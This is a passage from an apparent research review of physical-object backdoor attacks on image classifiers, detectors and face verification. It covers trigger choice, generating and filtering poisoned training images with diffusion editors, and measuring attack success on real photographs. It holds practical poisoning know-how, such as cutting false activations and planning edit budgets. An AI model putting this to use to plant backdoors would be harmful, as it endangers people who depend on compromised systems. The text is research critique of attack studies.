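If the trigger object appears in 5% of ordinary pictures and the ASR is 80%, the backdoor will send about 4% of ordinary pictures to the target class, or 400 out of 10,000. Some of those 400 may belong there anyway, and the ASR may be lower when the object is in the background than when a researcher has placed it in view. Even so, accuracy on ordinary pictures could fall by several points, which a careful developer would notice.

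The same calculation undermines the case for the moderate band. If its percentages measured how often objects appear together, at an ASR of 80% the classifier would assign between 8% and 40% of ordinary pictures to the target class. To keep that share below 1%, the object would have to appear in fewer than 1.25% of pictures, well inside the band that Yang and colleagues call low. Their advice is reasonable only if objects appear in LLaVA's suggestions much more often than in ordinary pictures.

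Objects that resemble the trigger add to the total, which is why Dao and colleagues photographed so many lookalikes. Results in *FlipVLA* (2026), a paper on backdoors in models that control robots, suggest a similar effect. With a red mug as the trigger, the robot succeeded at its task in less than 2% of trials. With mugs of other colours, it succeeded in 65% to 99%. The rates for orange mugs were comparatively low, from 65% to 83%, possibly because these mugs partly activated the backdoor.

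An attacker can reduce false activations by limiting the backdoor to one class, as Dao and colleagues did. If a tennis ball activated the backdoor only in pictures of cats, and a fifth of all pictures showed cats, a false activation rate of 4% would fall to 0.8%.

A common object also makes the backdoor harder to plant. The training set has 1,900 clean images and 100 poisoned ones. If 95 of the clean pictures of cats, bags, bottles and chairs already contain a book, the classifier is trained on 100 such pictures labelled "dog" and 95 labelled correctly. It cannot fit both groups by detecting a book, but it can by detecting the generator trace, which only the poisoned pictures have. A researcher who picks a common object should therefore find the clean training images that contain it and consider removing them.

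The trigger object needs a separate check for any existing link with the target class. For one pair of volunteers, Dao and colleagues measured an ASR of 26% with sunglasses before they added any pictures of the trigger. They think this happened because the person in the target class wore similar eyeglasses. Tennis balls could cause the same problem when the target class is "dog", as it was for Yang and colleagues, because many photographs show the two together. A classifier without a backdoor may already be more likely to predict "dog" when an image contains a ball.

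The argument for avoiding rare objects is that they would look suspicious. Wang and colleagues showed 40 people images of dogs with real harnesses and dogs with generated ones, and the participants were about as accurate at telling them apart as if they had guessed. This is good evidence that a suitable trigger can escape notice, but the study didn't test an unsuitable generated object, so it doesn't show how much suitability helps. It may not help much in dirty-label poisoning, because the wrong label still makes the image suspicious.

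Suitability and rarity can also conflict. *FlowHijack* (2026), another paper on robot models, proposes an upside-down cup in a kitchen or an open drawer at a desk as triggers that fit their surroundings. Both do fit, but open drawers are common.

### A tennis ball or a book

Yang and colleagues suggest that the tennis ball worked better than the book on photographs because tennis balls are nearly all the same size, shape and colour, while books vary in thickness and colour and can be open or closed. This is plausible, but their experiment also treated the two objects differently. They added the ball to randomly chosen pictures and the book only to pictures for which LLaVA had suggested one. If those were mostly indoor scenes, the classifier could have learned to associate the room with the target class.

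Using a tennis ball as the trigger tests whether a classifier trained on generated images will respond to a known object under real light and at real angles. A high attack success rate (ASR) on real photographs would show that the generator renders tennis balls well enough, but not that the method works for objects whose appearance varies.

Using a book as the trigger tests whether the classifier can learn a whole category from generated examples, which makes a low real ASR harder to interpret. The generator may have drawn too narrow a range of books, or books may be a difficult trigger even when every training image is a photograph. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher needs a second classifier trained on photographs of equally varied books. Reporting the ASR separately for open and closed books, or for different colours, also helps, because an average of 70% could mean that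 the backdoor works moderately well for all books, or perfectly for most and never for the rest.

An attacker may prefer one particular book as the trigger, such as a red hardback with a white spine, because other people's books would then be less likely to activate the backdoor. But an image generator may not produce the same cover twice from a written description, so photographing the book or pasting a picture of it into other images may be a better way to study this case. Wenger and colleagues assume in *Natural Backdoor Datasets* that examples of an object look fairly consistent, and they report that their experiments support this. But the experiments did not compare uniform triggers with varied ones, so the effect of variety remains uncertain.

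### Objects that are easy to draw

The insertion test removes objects that the editor draws badly, even if they would make realistic triggers. Bowls and napkins are common beside food, so an attacker could use either without attracting attention, but both failed Wang and colleagues' test. Results from a study that uses only the accepted triggers, which are nuts, herbs and berries, may not apply to bowls or napkins.

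This bias could make attacks look stronger than they are. Image generators and pretrained classifiers both learn from large collections of pictures, so an object that is common and distinctive in those collections may be easy for generators to draw and for classifiers to recognise. Objects that pass the test would then have a higher ASR than physical triggers in general. Nobody has measured this link, and the food-bag and bowl experiment cannot isolate this effect because those triggers also had fewer poisoned images. A fair comparison would use the same number of accepted images for every trigger and test each classifier on photographs.

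The bias also changes over time. Wang and colleagues expect better editors to widen the choice of triggers, so a candidate that failed in their test might pass with a newer model. Two studies that use the same threshold with different editors may therefore cover different kinds of object, and a difference in their average ASR may come from the triggers instead of the attacks. Publishing the full list of candidates with their insertion success rates, including the rejected ones, would let readers see whether the triggers differ. A researcher can also choose a few triggers before running the insertion test and keep them regardless of their scores, using photographs or pasted cut-outs for any that the editor cannot draw.

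## Making and filtering the triggered images

Yang and colleagues made triggered images in two ways. A researcher who has labelled photographs can edit the trigger object into some of them, while one who has only the class names must generate every picture from text. For the second case, they imagine an attacker who builds a "bait" dataset and publishes it, hoping others will train on it. This scenario is most plausible in fields such as medicine, where real pictures are confidential and hard to collect.

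### Editing existing photographs

For the first route, they edited ImageNet photographs of their five classes with InstructDiffusion at its default settings. The instruction was "Add tennis ball into the image", or the same with a book. It doesn't specify the object's position, size or lighting, so the editor determines all three.

Most of the original photograph is unchanged, including the cat, its pose and the room. The clean training images are ordinary photographs, so the classifier still learns from real pictures what cats and chairs look like.

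Another advantage of editing is that the researcher still has the original of every edited picture. If both go into the training set, the same cat appears once without a ball, labelled "cat", and once with a ball, labelled "dog". The classifier can't use the cat or the room to tell the two labels apart, because these are nearly identical in both pictures, but it can still use the generator trace, which only the edited copy carries. Wang and colleagues define their poisoned dataset so that each edited image replaces its original, which keeps the dataset the same size but loses the matched pairs.

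### Generating whole pictures

For the second route, Yang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion with the Realistic Vision parameters, which are tuned for photorealistic images. Their prompts list a subject, a trigger, an action (for cats and dogs only), a background and stock phrases for good image quality. A prompt might begin "cat, tennis ball, sleeping, living room".

They also set the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt affects the picture, to 2. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference:

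$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,\big[\varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the encoded empty prompt, $w$ is the guidance scale, and the other symbols are the same as in the training loss for diffusion models. With $w = 1$ the program uses only the prediction made with the prompt. A common default for Stable Diffusion is 7.5, so 2 is a low setting. Low settings usually give more varied pictures, which is good for training a classifier, but the ball may be missing more often.

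Since there is no original image to preserve, all the variety in the dataset has to come from the prompts and the starting noise. A researcher whose prompts describe ten backgrounds will get many versions of ten kinds of place, while even a modest collection of photographs contains hundreds of kinds.

Yang and colleagues point out that a researcher can also mix real, edited and generated pictures. Combining real clean photographs with fully generated triggered pictures is probably the worst mixture for studying a physical trigger. The two groups would differ in lighting, composition and traces left by the generator as well as in the ball, and the classifier could use any of these differences to tell them apart.

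### Whether the clean pictures are synthetic too

There is strong evidence that the clean training pictures in the second route were also generated, although the paper never states this outright. If they were, the results of that route mean something different.

The researcher in this scenario has class names but no pictures, and so has no photographs to use as clean examples.

The published clean accuracies support the same reading. In the editing route they range from 92.8% to 94.9%, and each matches a whole number of correct answers out of the 750 validation photographs. In the generation route they range from 99.4% to 99.9%, and some are impossible with 750 pictures. For example, one is 99.57%, but 746 correct answers would give 99.47% and 747 would give 99.60%. All ten figures match whole numbers out of 3,000. The researchers must therefore have used a different clean test set for this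 route, most likely a generated one.

For the training pictures, the best evidence is the classifiers' accuracy on new photographs without a trigger. At a poisoning rate of 10%, which both routes used, the classifiers from the editing route classified 79% of these photographs correctly, compared with 58% to 61% for those from the generation route. If both had learned from the same clean ImageNet photographs, the gap should have been much smaller.

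So the second route almost certainly replaces photographs everywhere except in the final test. Its clean accuracy of nearly 100% shows that the classifier can tell Stable Diffusion's cats from its chairs, which is easier than sorting photographs. This replacement also means that comparing the two routes changes both the clean and the triggered pictures. The paper gives 18,741 as the number of ImageNet training photographs but doesn't give the size of the generated training set, so readers cannot convert the second route's poisoning rates into numbers of images.

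### Where the object ends up

The edited tennis balls were generally small, and the edited books were usually in the background. Stable Diffusion usually generated either object large and in the foreground. Yang and colleagues did not measure this difference, but they believe it is the main reason the generated triggers worked better. On synthetic test images at a poisoning rate of 10%, the ASR for the tennis ball was 80% with edited pictures and 88% with generated ones. For the book, it was 77% and 97%.

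The explanation is plausible because a large object is easier to detect. But each classifier's test images came from the same generator as its training images, so the generated test also had larger triggers, and the clean pictures differed too. To isolate the effect of size, a researcher could compare the routes on pictures where the trigger covers a similar share of the image. In the 224 by 224 pixel pictures the classifier received, a ball 22 pixels wide covers less than 1% of the image, and one 90 pixels wide covers about 13%.

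The trigger's size also limits what a test on synthetic images can show about real use. A tennis ball in front of a door camera may be several metres away. If every training picture has a ball as large as the cat's head, the classifier may never have learned to respond to a distant one. Neither of Yang and colleagues' prompts specifies a size. A researcher could add phrases such as "a small tennis ball on the floor in the background", then check whether the generator follows them.

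### Missing balls and missing cats

Both routes sometimes fail. Yang and colleagues report that some images lacked the trigger or the main subject, and others had unnatural parts that might make a person suspicious. They don't say how often this happened. These failures affect a dirty-label experiment differently.

If the ball is missing, the training set gains a picture of a cat labeled "dog" for no visible reason. If this happens in a fifth of the poisoned images, a nominal poisoning rate of 5% is really 4%. That loss is small, but the faulty images still contain the generator trace, so they also train the classifier to associate the trace alone with "dog".

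If the cat is missing, the picture shows a tennis ball labelled "dog". This links the ball to the target class, but it is an easy example. During an attack, the classifier has to predict "dog" despite the evidence of a cat, and a picture without a cat doesn't train it to do that.

The same faults distort the ASR measured on synthetic test images. Images without the ball lower it, and images without the cat probably raise it, so a strong backdoor tested on some images without the ball could have the same ASR as a weaker one tested on some images without the cat.

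### Why the usual quality scores don't help

Researchers who build image generators commonly judge them with two scores, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and the Inception Score. Yang and colleagues rejected both because they needed a score for each picture. FID passes real and generated pictures through a standard image classifier, records the features it computes, and compares the two groups:

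$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The vectors $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and generated pictures, and the matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how the features vary within each group. A lower score means the groups are more alike. A single picture has no variation, so a researcher cannot use FID to decide whether to keep it.

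FID would be a poor measure of edited pictures even if the researcher only wanted a score for the whole collection. An editor that added no tennis balls and returned every photograph unchanged would get a perfect FID of zero against the originals.

The Inception Score uses the same kind of classifier in another way:

$$\text{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\Vert\, p(y)\big)\Big)$$

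Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's distribution over classes for picture $x$, $p(y)$ is the average distribution over all the pictures, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how different the two are. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each picture and the collection covers many classes. A researcher could calculate the inner term for a single picture, but it would mostly measure whether something in the picture is easy to recognise, so a clear picture of a cat with no ball would score very well.

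### Ranking with ImageReward

Yang and colleagues instead used ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences to score how well a picture matches a text and how good it looks. They scored each picture against a sentence of the form "A photo of a cat with a tennis ball" and kept as many of the top-scoring pictures as the poisoning rate required.

Because the sentence names both the subject and the trigger, a picture that lacks either should get a lower score. But the score combines content and appearance in a single number, so an attractive picture of a cat with no ball could outrank a grainy one with the ball half hidden behind a chair leg. The grainy picture is more useful for a backdoor that has to work on ordinary photographs.

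Ranking also hides shortages of usable images. Suppose a researcher needs 937 triggered images and makes 2,000, of which only 800 contain a ball. Even with a perfect ranking, the top 937 would include 137 images without a ball. The researcher would record a poisoning rate of 5% and have no sign that some of the images lacked the trigger. Yang and colleagues show the highest- and lowest-ranked images for each class, but they don't publish the number of candidates or the lowest score they accepted, so a reader cannot judge how strict their selection was.

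Choosing the top-scoring images changes the dataset even when every candidate contains a ball. ImageReward probably gives higher scores to images with large, well-lit balls near the subject, since those match the sentence most clearly. The classifier would then train on the easiest examples. This could explain part of the difference between edited and generated pictures, because the generated ones had better scores as well as larger triggers.

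The better ImageReward scores don't show that generated pictures would attract less suspicion from a person checking the data, as Yang and colleagues conclude they would. ImageReward was trained to predict preference, and people can prefer a polished picture and still recognise it as artificial. A much better test would be to ask people to pick out the poisoned pictures, as Wang and colleagues did with 40 participants.

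### Asking yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues check each edited picture separately. They ask GPT-4, a vision-language model, whether the picture meets criteria such as the presence of the trigger and its fit with the surroundings. The picture passes only if every answer is yes. If it fails, the program randomly changes the editor's settings and tries again, up to three times in total, before discarding the photograph. According to Yang and colleagues, an earlier version of the method checked for the trigger with a program that writes captions for regions of a picture.

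Because the filter applies a fixed standard, the poisoning rate falls below its target when too few edits pass, as happened with the food bag and the bowl. Visual appeal does not affect whether an edit passes, so a small, dim tennis ball is as acceptable as a large one if the model detects it.

Filtering by the compatibility question removes pictures that look odd, even when the trigger is clearly visible. That makes sense for an attacker who wants to avoid attention, but it may be a mistake for a researcher who wants varied training pictures, because real tennis balls do end up in odd places, such as on a bookshelf. Neither of the two criteria above covers whether the main subject is still intact, though a criterion such as "The image shows a cat" would be easy to add.

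In all their classification experiments, Wang and colleagues found that the filter raised the ASR on synthetic test images, by up to about 10 percentage points with the ResNet-18 classifier. Some of the gain may have come from differences in the test images. If they filtered the test images only when they filtered the training images, the unfiltered tests would have included pictures with no trigger, which would lower the ASR of even a perfect backdoor. A fair comparison would use the same checked test images for classifiers trained with and without the filter.

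The model that answers the questions also makes mistakes, and these matter most for objects that the editor draws badly. Let $p$ be the true share of edits that contain the object, $a$ the share of good edits that the checker accepts, and $b$ the share of bad edits that it accepts by mistake. The share of accepted pictures without the object is then

$$\frac{(1-p)\,b}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}.$$

Suppose a checker accepts 95% of good edits and 10% of bad ones. If the editor succeeds 80% of the time, under 3% of the accepted pictures lack the trigger object. If it succeeds only 20% of the time, about 30% do. Extra attempts produce more accepted pictures but don't lower this proportion, because each attempt has the same chance of producing a bad edit that the checker accepts.

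A researcher can estimate the real proportion by looking through a random sample of accepted pictures. If 10 out of 200 lack the ball, the share in the whole dataset is probably between about 3% and 9%. This check takes perhaps half an hour, and I would trust it more than another automatic score.

The two kinds of filter also work well together. A researcher can use yes-or-no questions to remove pictures that lack the ball or the cat, then choose at random from the rest instead of taking the highest-scoring ones. This keeps the small, shaded and half-hidden balls that a ranking would tend to exclude.

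### How many edits 937 poisoned images take

The five-class training set has 18,741 photographs, so a poisoning rate of 5% requires about 937 poisoned images if they replace clean ones. Suppose that half of all edits pass the check and that each photograph gets up to three independent attempts. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.5)^3 = 0.875.$$

The researcher therefore needs about $937 / 0.875 \approx 1{,}071$ source photographs. Every source gets a first attempt, half need a second and a quarter need a third, for an average of 1.75 attempts per source and a total of about 1,874 edits. At ten seconds per edit, one processor would finish in a little over five hours. At the same success rate, the 65,000 triggered images for all of ImageNet would take 130,000 edits, or about 15 days.

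With exactly 1,071 sources, the researcher would fall short of 937 about half the time, because the number of successes varies by chance. About 1,100 sources would almost always be enough. Wang and colleagues start with 1.5 times as many photographs as they need. Here that would be about 1,406, which is more than enough at this success rate.

The assumption that attempts are independent may be too optimistic. A close-up of a cat's face, for example, may have no room for a ball, however many times it is edited. In the extreme case, half the photographs always work and half never do, so the first attempt still succeeds 50% of the time but retries are useless. The researcher then needs 1,874 sources and about 3,748 edits, because each of the 937 photographs that never work uses up all three attempts. Comparing the success rates of first, second and third attempts would show whether the truth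 is closer to this case or to independence.

Success rates can also differ between classes. If an edit works 80% of the time for chairs and 20% for bottles, then after three attempts 99% of the chair photographs have a ball but only 49% of the bottle photographs do, so the model would learn the backdoor from about twice as many chairs as bottles. If "dog" is the target class, the researcher can avoid this by setting a quota of about 234 poisoned images for each of the other four classes and continuing until every quota is full.

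A quota doesn't correct selection bias within a class. For example, the bottle photographs that pass the filter may mostly show bottles on wide, empty tables, where a ball is easy to add. The simplest way to notice this is to compare the rejected photographs with the accepted ones.

### What to record

Another researcher can repeat or criticise a synthetic dataset only if its documentation covers how each picture was made and how many others the filter removed. Yang and colleagues name their generators and publish their prompt templates and guidance scale, but they give no random seeds or rejection counts. Wang and colleagues publish the limit of three attempts, the surplus of source photographs and, for two difficult triggers, the poisoning rate they actually reached. A complete record would contain:

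- the exact version of the generator or editor and of its parameters, since a name such as "Realistic Vision" covers several releases
- the full prompt for every picture, including the background and any stock phrases
- the random seed, the number of steps and the guidance settings for every picture (a pipeline that changes its settings after a failure will have different values for different pictures)
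- the source photograph of every edited picture, and whether the original stayed in the training set
- the version of the filter, with its questions or its lowest accepted score
- the number of attempts, passes and rejections for each class
- the poisoning rate actually reached, with the number of clean and poisoned images behind it
- the result of a check by hand on a random sample
- whether the clean training and test pictures are photographs or generated.

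A seed may not reproduce an image exactly, because the result can differ slightly with the hardware or software version. A company that offers an editor only through its own website can also change or withdraw it. Publishing the images themselves is safer, and 937 images are a small download. The rejected images are worth publishing too, because other researchers could then apply a different filter to the same candidates and see how much the ASR depends on the filter.

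### Which generators researchers have tried

The choice is narrow so far.

| Study | Task | Generator | Trigger objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Classifying dogs and food | Null-text Inversion | Red flower, harness, nuts, strawberry |
| Wang and colleagues | Object detection | InstructDiffusion | Lemon, beach ball |
| Wang and colleagues | Face verification | Stable Diffusion with IP-Adapter and ControlNet | Green glasses, bandanas |
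| Yang and colleagues | Classifying five kinds of object and animal | InstructDiffusion | Tennis ball, book |
| Yang and colleagues | The same | Stable Diffusion with Realistic Vision | Tennis ball, book |

Null-text Inversion adjusts the encoded empty prompt, the $\varnothing$ in the guidance formula, at each step until the diffusion model closely reproduces the original photograph from noise. The user then changes the description to include the new object. IP-Adapter lets the user supply a picture as part of the prompt, which could help with a trigger that is hard to describe in words, such as one particular red book. ControlNet keeps the layout of an existing picture.

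Sun, Jiang and colleagues used a diffusion model to add accessories such as bags and hats to pictures of pedestrians. Their target was person re-identification, the task of recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras.

Wang and colleagues also compared editors. When tested on photographs of the real objects, classifiers trained on images from Null-text Inversion, which they consider the more advanced editor, had a higher ASR than those trained on images from InstructPix2Pix. Both had a higher ASR than classifiers trained on images with pasted objects. An attack may therefore look weak only because the editor was poor.

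All the generators in the table date from 2022 and 2023. A limited search in October 2026 found no backdoor study that used an image editor from 2025 or 2026 to add physical triggers to a classifier's training data, though it may have missed some. Recent work that combines editors with backdoors mostly attacks the editor itself, as in *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking* (2025). The 2026 attack *DETOUR* took its trigger from views of a real mug.

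The published failure rates may therefore be out of date. Wang and colleagues expect quality checks to matter less as editors improve, which is probably right for small datasets. In the example with 937 images, an editor that succeeded 95% of the time would need about 986 edits instead of 1,874. But in an unfiltered set of 65,000 triggered images, a 5% failure rate would still leave 3,250 faulty pictures. A useful first experiment would be to run the 14 food triggers through a current editor and check the results with the same questions and by hand, to see whether triggers such as the napkin still fail.

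## Testing the classifier on photographs of the real object

Only photographs can show whether a classifier trained on generated tennis balls also responds to real ones, however carefully the researcher filters the generated images. At least three groups have run this test after training on triggers generated by a diffusion model. Most of the attack success rates (ASRs) they measured on photographs were between about 60% and 95%. These rates are usually lower than the ASRs on synthetic test images, sometimes by more than 30 percentage points.

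### Five classes and eight cameras

Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small standard image classifier, on their five classes. They then photographed dogs, cats, bags, bottles and chairs with seven phones and a compact camera. Their class counts add up to 332 photographs with no trigger, 606 with a tennis ball and 292 with a book, though they print the book total as 238. The table gives their results in per cent.

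| Training images | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Synthetic ASR | Real ASR | Clean accuracy | Real clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Ball | 5 | 76.8 | 80.5 | 94.3 | 81.7 |
| Edited | Ball | 10 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 94.9 | 78.6 |
| Edited | Book | 5 | 75.6 | 66.5 | 93.2 | 79.2 |
| Edited | Book | 10 | 77.0 | 71.1 | 92.8 | 78.6 |
| Generated | Ball | 10 | 88.0 | 91.5 | 99.6 | 58.4 |
| Generated | Ball | 20 | 90.4 | 94.8 | 99.5 | 58.4 |
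| Generated | Ball | 30 | 88.2 | 92.3 | 99.6 | 61.2 |
| Generated | Ball | 40 | 89.3 | 91.7 | 99.7 | 55.7 |
| Generated | Ball | 50 | 88.6 | 86.4 | 99.6 | 58.4 |
| Generated | Book | 10 | 96.9 | 57.8 | 99.8 | 61.2 |
| Generated | Book | 20 | 97.8 | 74.2 | 99.9 | 61.2 |
| Generated | Book | 30 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 99.7 | 64.2 |
| Generated | Book | 40 | 98.3 | 83.3 | 99.7 | 61.5 |
| Generated | Book | 50 | 98.5 | 74.9 | 99.5 | 58.7 |

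With edited training images, the ball did about as well on photographs as on edited test images, while the book lost 6 to 9 points. The real clean accuracy was close to 80%, 13 to 16 points below the accuracy on ImageNet's validation pictures. Yang and colleagues attribute this drop to differences between ImageNet and their photographs. They don't report the accuracy of a classifier without a backdoor on the same photographs, so the backdoor may also have contributed.

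The generated images raised the real ASR for the ball from 86% to 95%. But these classifiers misclassified about four in ten ordinary photographs, even though they classified more than 99% of the study's own clean test images correctly. A developer who tried one on a few dozen snapshots would probably reject it.

The results for the book show most clearly that synthetic tests can mislead. On generated test images, the book scored 7 to 10 points higher than the ball at every poisoning rate, but on photographs it scored 8 to 34 points lower. A researcher without photographs would have wrongly concluded that the book was the stronger trigger.

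The generated test also did a poor job of separating the five book classifiers. Their synthetic ASRs lie within 1.6 points of each other, while their real ASRs span 26 points. The first four classifiers rank in the same order on both tests, but the fifth has the highest synthetic ASR and a real ASR of only 75%.

For both objects, the real ASR rises with the poisoning rate and then falls at 50%. Yang and colleagues report only one number for each setting, with no spread over repeated training runs, so the fall could be a real effect or an unlucky run.

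### Whether the dogs were counted

Photographs of dogs inflate the ASR when "dog" is the target class, so a real ASR should exclude them. Yang and colleagues define the real ASR as accuracy on photographs that show one of the class objects with the trigger, and they don't mention excluding any class. Their percentages suggest that they included the photographs of dogs.

A percentage from a test on $N$ photographs must equal a whole number of successes divided by $N$. All seven real ASRs for the ball match a whole number out of 601. For example, 484/601 is 80.53% and 570/601 is 94.84%, as published. A random percentage with two decimals would match some count out of 601 about 6% of the time, so seven matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. For the book, six of the seven figures match a whole number out of 287. The seventh, 66.47%, falls between 190/287 and 191/287 and may be a misprint.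 All fourteen real clean accuracies match a whole number out of 327.

These three denominators are each five below the totals for all five classes, which are 606, 292 and 332. One missing photograph per class would explain the difference. Without dogs, the totals would be 442 for the ball and 247 for the book, or 438 and 243 with one photograph missing from each class. None of the published real ASRs is consistent with any of these four numbers as the denominator.

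This is an inference from rounding, and Yang and colleagues may have an explanation that their paper doesn't give. The counts come from the March 2024 version. The abstract of their later version, for ICLR 2025, repeats the claim of an "impressive attack success rate" on real photographs but gives no figures that would confirm or correct the counts.

The effect on the results is moderate. With one photograph missing per class, the ball test contains 163 dogs and 438 other subjects. If the classifier recognised every dog, 163 of its 484 successes were correct answers, and the ASR on the other four classes is

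$$\frac{484 - 163}{601 - 163} = \frac{321}{438} \approx 73\%.$$

The published figure is 80.5%. The corrected figure is at least 73%, and it would be about 77% if the classifier labeled only nine in ten of the dogs "dog".

Dogs make up 27% of the ball photographs and 15% of the book photographs, so counting them raises the ball's ASR more. Counting them could also explain why the edited ball seemed to work slightly better on photographs than on edited test images. The ASRs on synthetic images may include dogs too. They are consistent with test sets of 500 edited images and 3,000 generated images, but either total could be split evenly among four classes or five, so the totals don't show whether dogs were included.

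### Photographs that the classifier would call "dog" anyway

Low real clean accuracy can also inflate the real ASR, as it probably did with the earrings in face recognition. If the attack's target class is "dog", each photograph of a cat or chair that the classifier would have labeled "dog" even without the trigger counts as a success for the attack.

The classifier trained on generated images with the ball at a 10% poisoning rate labelled 191 of the 327 ordinary photographs correctly and 136 incorrectly. The published figures don't break down these errors. At worst, all 136 were photographs of cats, bags, bottles or chairs that it labelled "dog". There were about 239 photographs of those four classes, so it could have labelled up to 57% of them "dog" even though none showed the ball.

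The table shows this worst case for the four classifiers with a poisoning rate of 10%. The third column is calculated on the assumption that the classifier recognised every dog. All figures are percentages.

| Training images and trigger | Published real ASR | Lowest real ASR without dogs | Highest possible share called "dog" without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, ball | 82 | 75 | 29 |
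| Edited, book | 71 | 66 | 29 |
| Generated, ball | 92 | 88 | 57 |
| Generated, book | 58 | 50 | 53 |

Even under this harsh assumption, the real object must have changed many of the classifier's answers in the first three results. The fourth result is less certain, because a classifier that ignores books could in principle have reached the same real ASR as the generated book at 10% poisoning. The errors were probably spread over several classes, so the true figure in the last column is likely to be much lower, but without it a reader cannot calculate how much of the 58% is due to the book. Reporting that figure, along with a baseline from a classifier trained without poison, would have answered the question with almost no extra work.

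### One hundred photographs per trigger

*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* covers more triggers with fewer photographs. Its classifiers sort either 15 dog breeds, with the Maltese as the target class, or 11 kinds of food, with bread as the target. For each trigger, Wang and colleagues collected 100 pictures with the real object in the scene. They took more than 70% of them with an iPhone 12 and found the rest on social media. They excluded the target class from their tests, so the problem with the dog photographs does not arise here.

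They tested two networks, ResNet-18 and the older and much larger VGG19-BN. The table shows the ASR in per cent, first on edited test images with 5% poisoning and then on photographs at four poisoning rates.

| Network | Trigger | Edited, 5% | Real, 5% | Real, 10% | Real, 20% | Real, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Red flower | 95.7 | 65 | 79 | 83 | 89 |
| ResNet-18 | Harness | 89.7 | 61 | 70 | 79 | 83 |
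| ResNet-18 | Nuts | 93.9 | 60 | 71 | 80 | 81 |
| ResNet-18 | Strawberry | 91.2 | 62 | 69 | 72 | 83 |
| VGG19-BN | Red flower | 97.2 | 65 | 74 | 83 | 88 |
| VGG19-BN | Harness | 92.2 | 68 | 74 | 83 | 85 |
| VGG19-BN | Nuts | 97.2 | 59 | 68 | 75 | 100 |
| VGG19-BN | Strawberry | 94.1 | 61 | 70 | 72 | 100 |

With only 100 photographs, each real ASR is a rough estimate. If $\hat{p}$ is the observed share of successes in $n$ independent photographs, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval of

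$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For 65 successes in 100, the interval runs from about 55% to 74%. At 5% poisoning, the ASRs on photographs range from 59% to 68%, and these differences are too small for the test to rank the four triggers. The test does show that all four work less well on photographs than on edited images. Their ASRs are 24 to 38 points lower on photographs, and the upper end of every interval is far below the ASR on edited images.

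Yang and colleagues found a much smaller drop with edited training images, but their synthetic ASR was also much lower, at 76% to 80%. Wang and colleagues had checked their edited images one by one, and a test set with few missing triggers allows a higher synthetic ASR and so a larger drop. The drop is a poor basis for comparing the two studies because it depends on the quality of the synthetic test as well as on the backdoor. The real ASRs aren't directly comparable either, since telling a beagle from a Maltese is a different task from telling a cat from a chair.

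The real ASR rises with each increase in the poisoning rate in all eight rows of the table. The rows aren't fully independent, because both networks were tested on the same photographs, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. On edited images, the ASR was already above 89% at the lowest poisoning rate, so it had little room to rise. A researcher who tuned the poisoning rate on edited images would stop at 5% or 10% and miss most of the improvement on photographs.

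The choice of network mattered little up to a poisoning rate of 20%. Averaged over the four triggers, the real ASR was 62% for ResNet-18 and 63% for VGG19-BN at the lowest rate, and about 78% for both at 20%. At 30%, the averages were 84% and 93%. The whole difference comes from the two food triggers with VGG19-BN, which rose from 75% and 72% to 100%, while the other six rows of the table rose by between 1 and 11 points. The backdoor may have become much stronger, or the classifier may have started to call almost any food "bread". Wang and colleagues give no real clean accuracy for these photographs, so the two 100% scores deserve less weight than the rest of the table.

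### Lemons, beach balls and green glasses

Wang and colleagues also tested object detectors. They trained one kind of backdoor to remove all the detector's boxes around objects when a lemon or a beach ball is in view, and another to make the detector label every object an aeroplane. For each trigger, they again used 100 pictures of the real object.

With the detector YOLOv4, the vanishing attack succeeded for 97% to 99% of the objects in the photographs, about the same as on edited images. The aeroplane attack succeeded for 70% to 80%, compared with 81% to 86% on edited images. With a second detector, Faster R-CNN, the aeroplane attack succeeded for 71% to 78% on photographs.

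The vanishing attack's near-perfect success rate counts any object the detector would have missed anyway. An ordinary detector often misses a cat but rarely labels one as an aeroplane, so the aeroplane attack's success rates, though lower, are better evidence that the real lemon and beach ball activated the backdoor.

The third task was face verification, deciding whether two pictures show the same person. The attacker wants anyone who wears the trigger to pass as the target person. At a poisoning rate of only 1%, the real ASR was 81% for green glasses and 92% for bandanas.

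To compare generated glasses with pasted ones, Wang and colleagues made a second poisoned training set by photographing the green glasses, cutting them out and pasting them onto faces. Both training sets gave an ASR of 91% on digital test images. On photographs of people wearing the glasses, the ASR was 63% with the pasted set and 81% with the generated set, an 18-point difference that the digital test had not shown.

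The exact size of that difference is uncertain. The researchers took 50 photographs with the trigger and 50 without, then combined them into pairs for the test. One photograph can appear in many pairs, so a single unusual face can affect many results.

### Printing the edited image and photographing it

As a shortcut, some studies print an edited test image, photograph the print and give the new photograph to the classifier. Wang and colleagues did this with an iPhone 12 in natural light, at a distance of 30 to 40 centimetres. The table compares the results with those for real objects, as ASR in per cent.

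| Network | Poisoning rate | Red flower, print | Red flower, real | Nuts, print | Nuts, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 97.6 | 65 | 93.3 | 60 |
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 95.2 | 79 | 100 | 71 |
| VGG19-BN | 5 | 90.5 | 65 | 96.7 | 59 |
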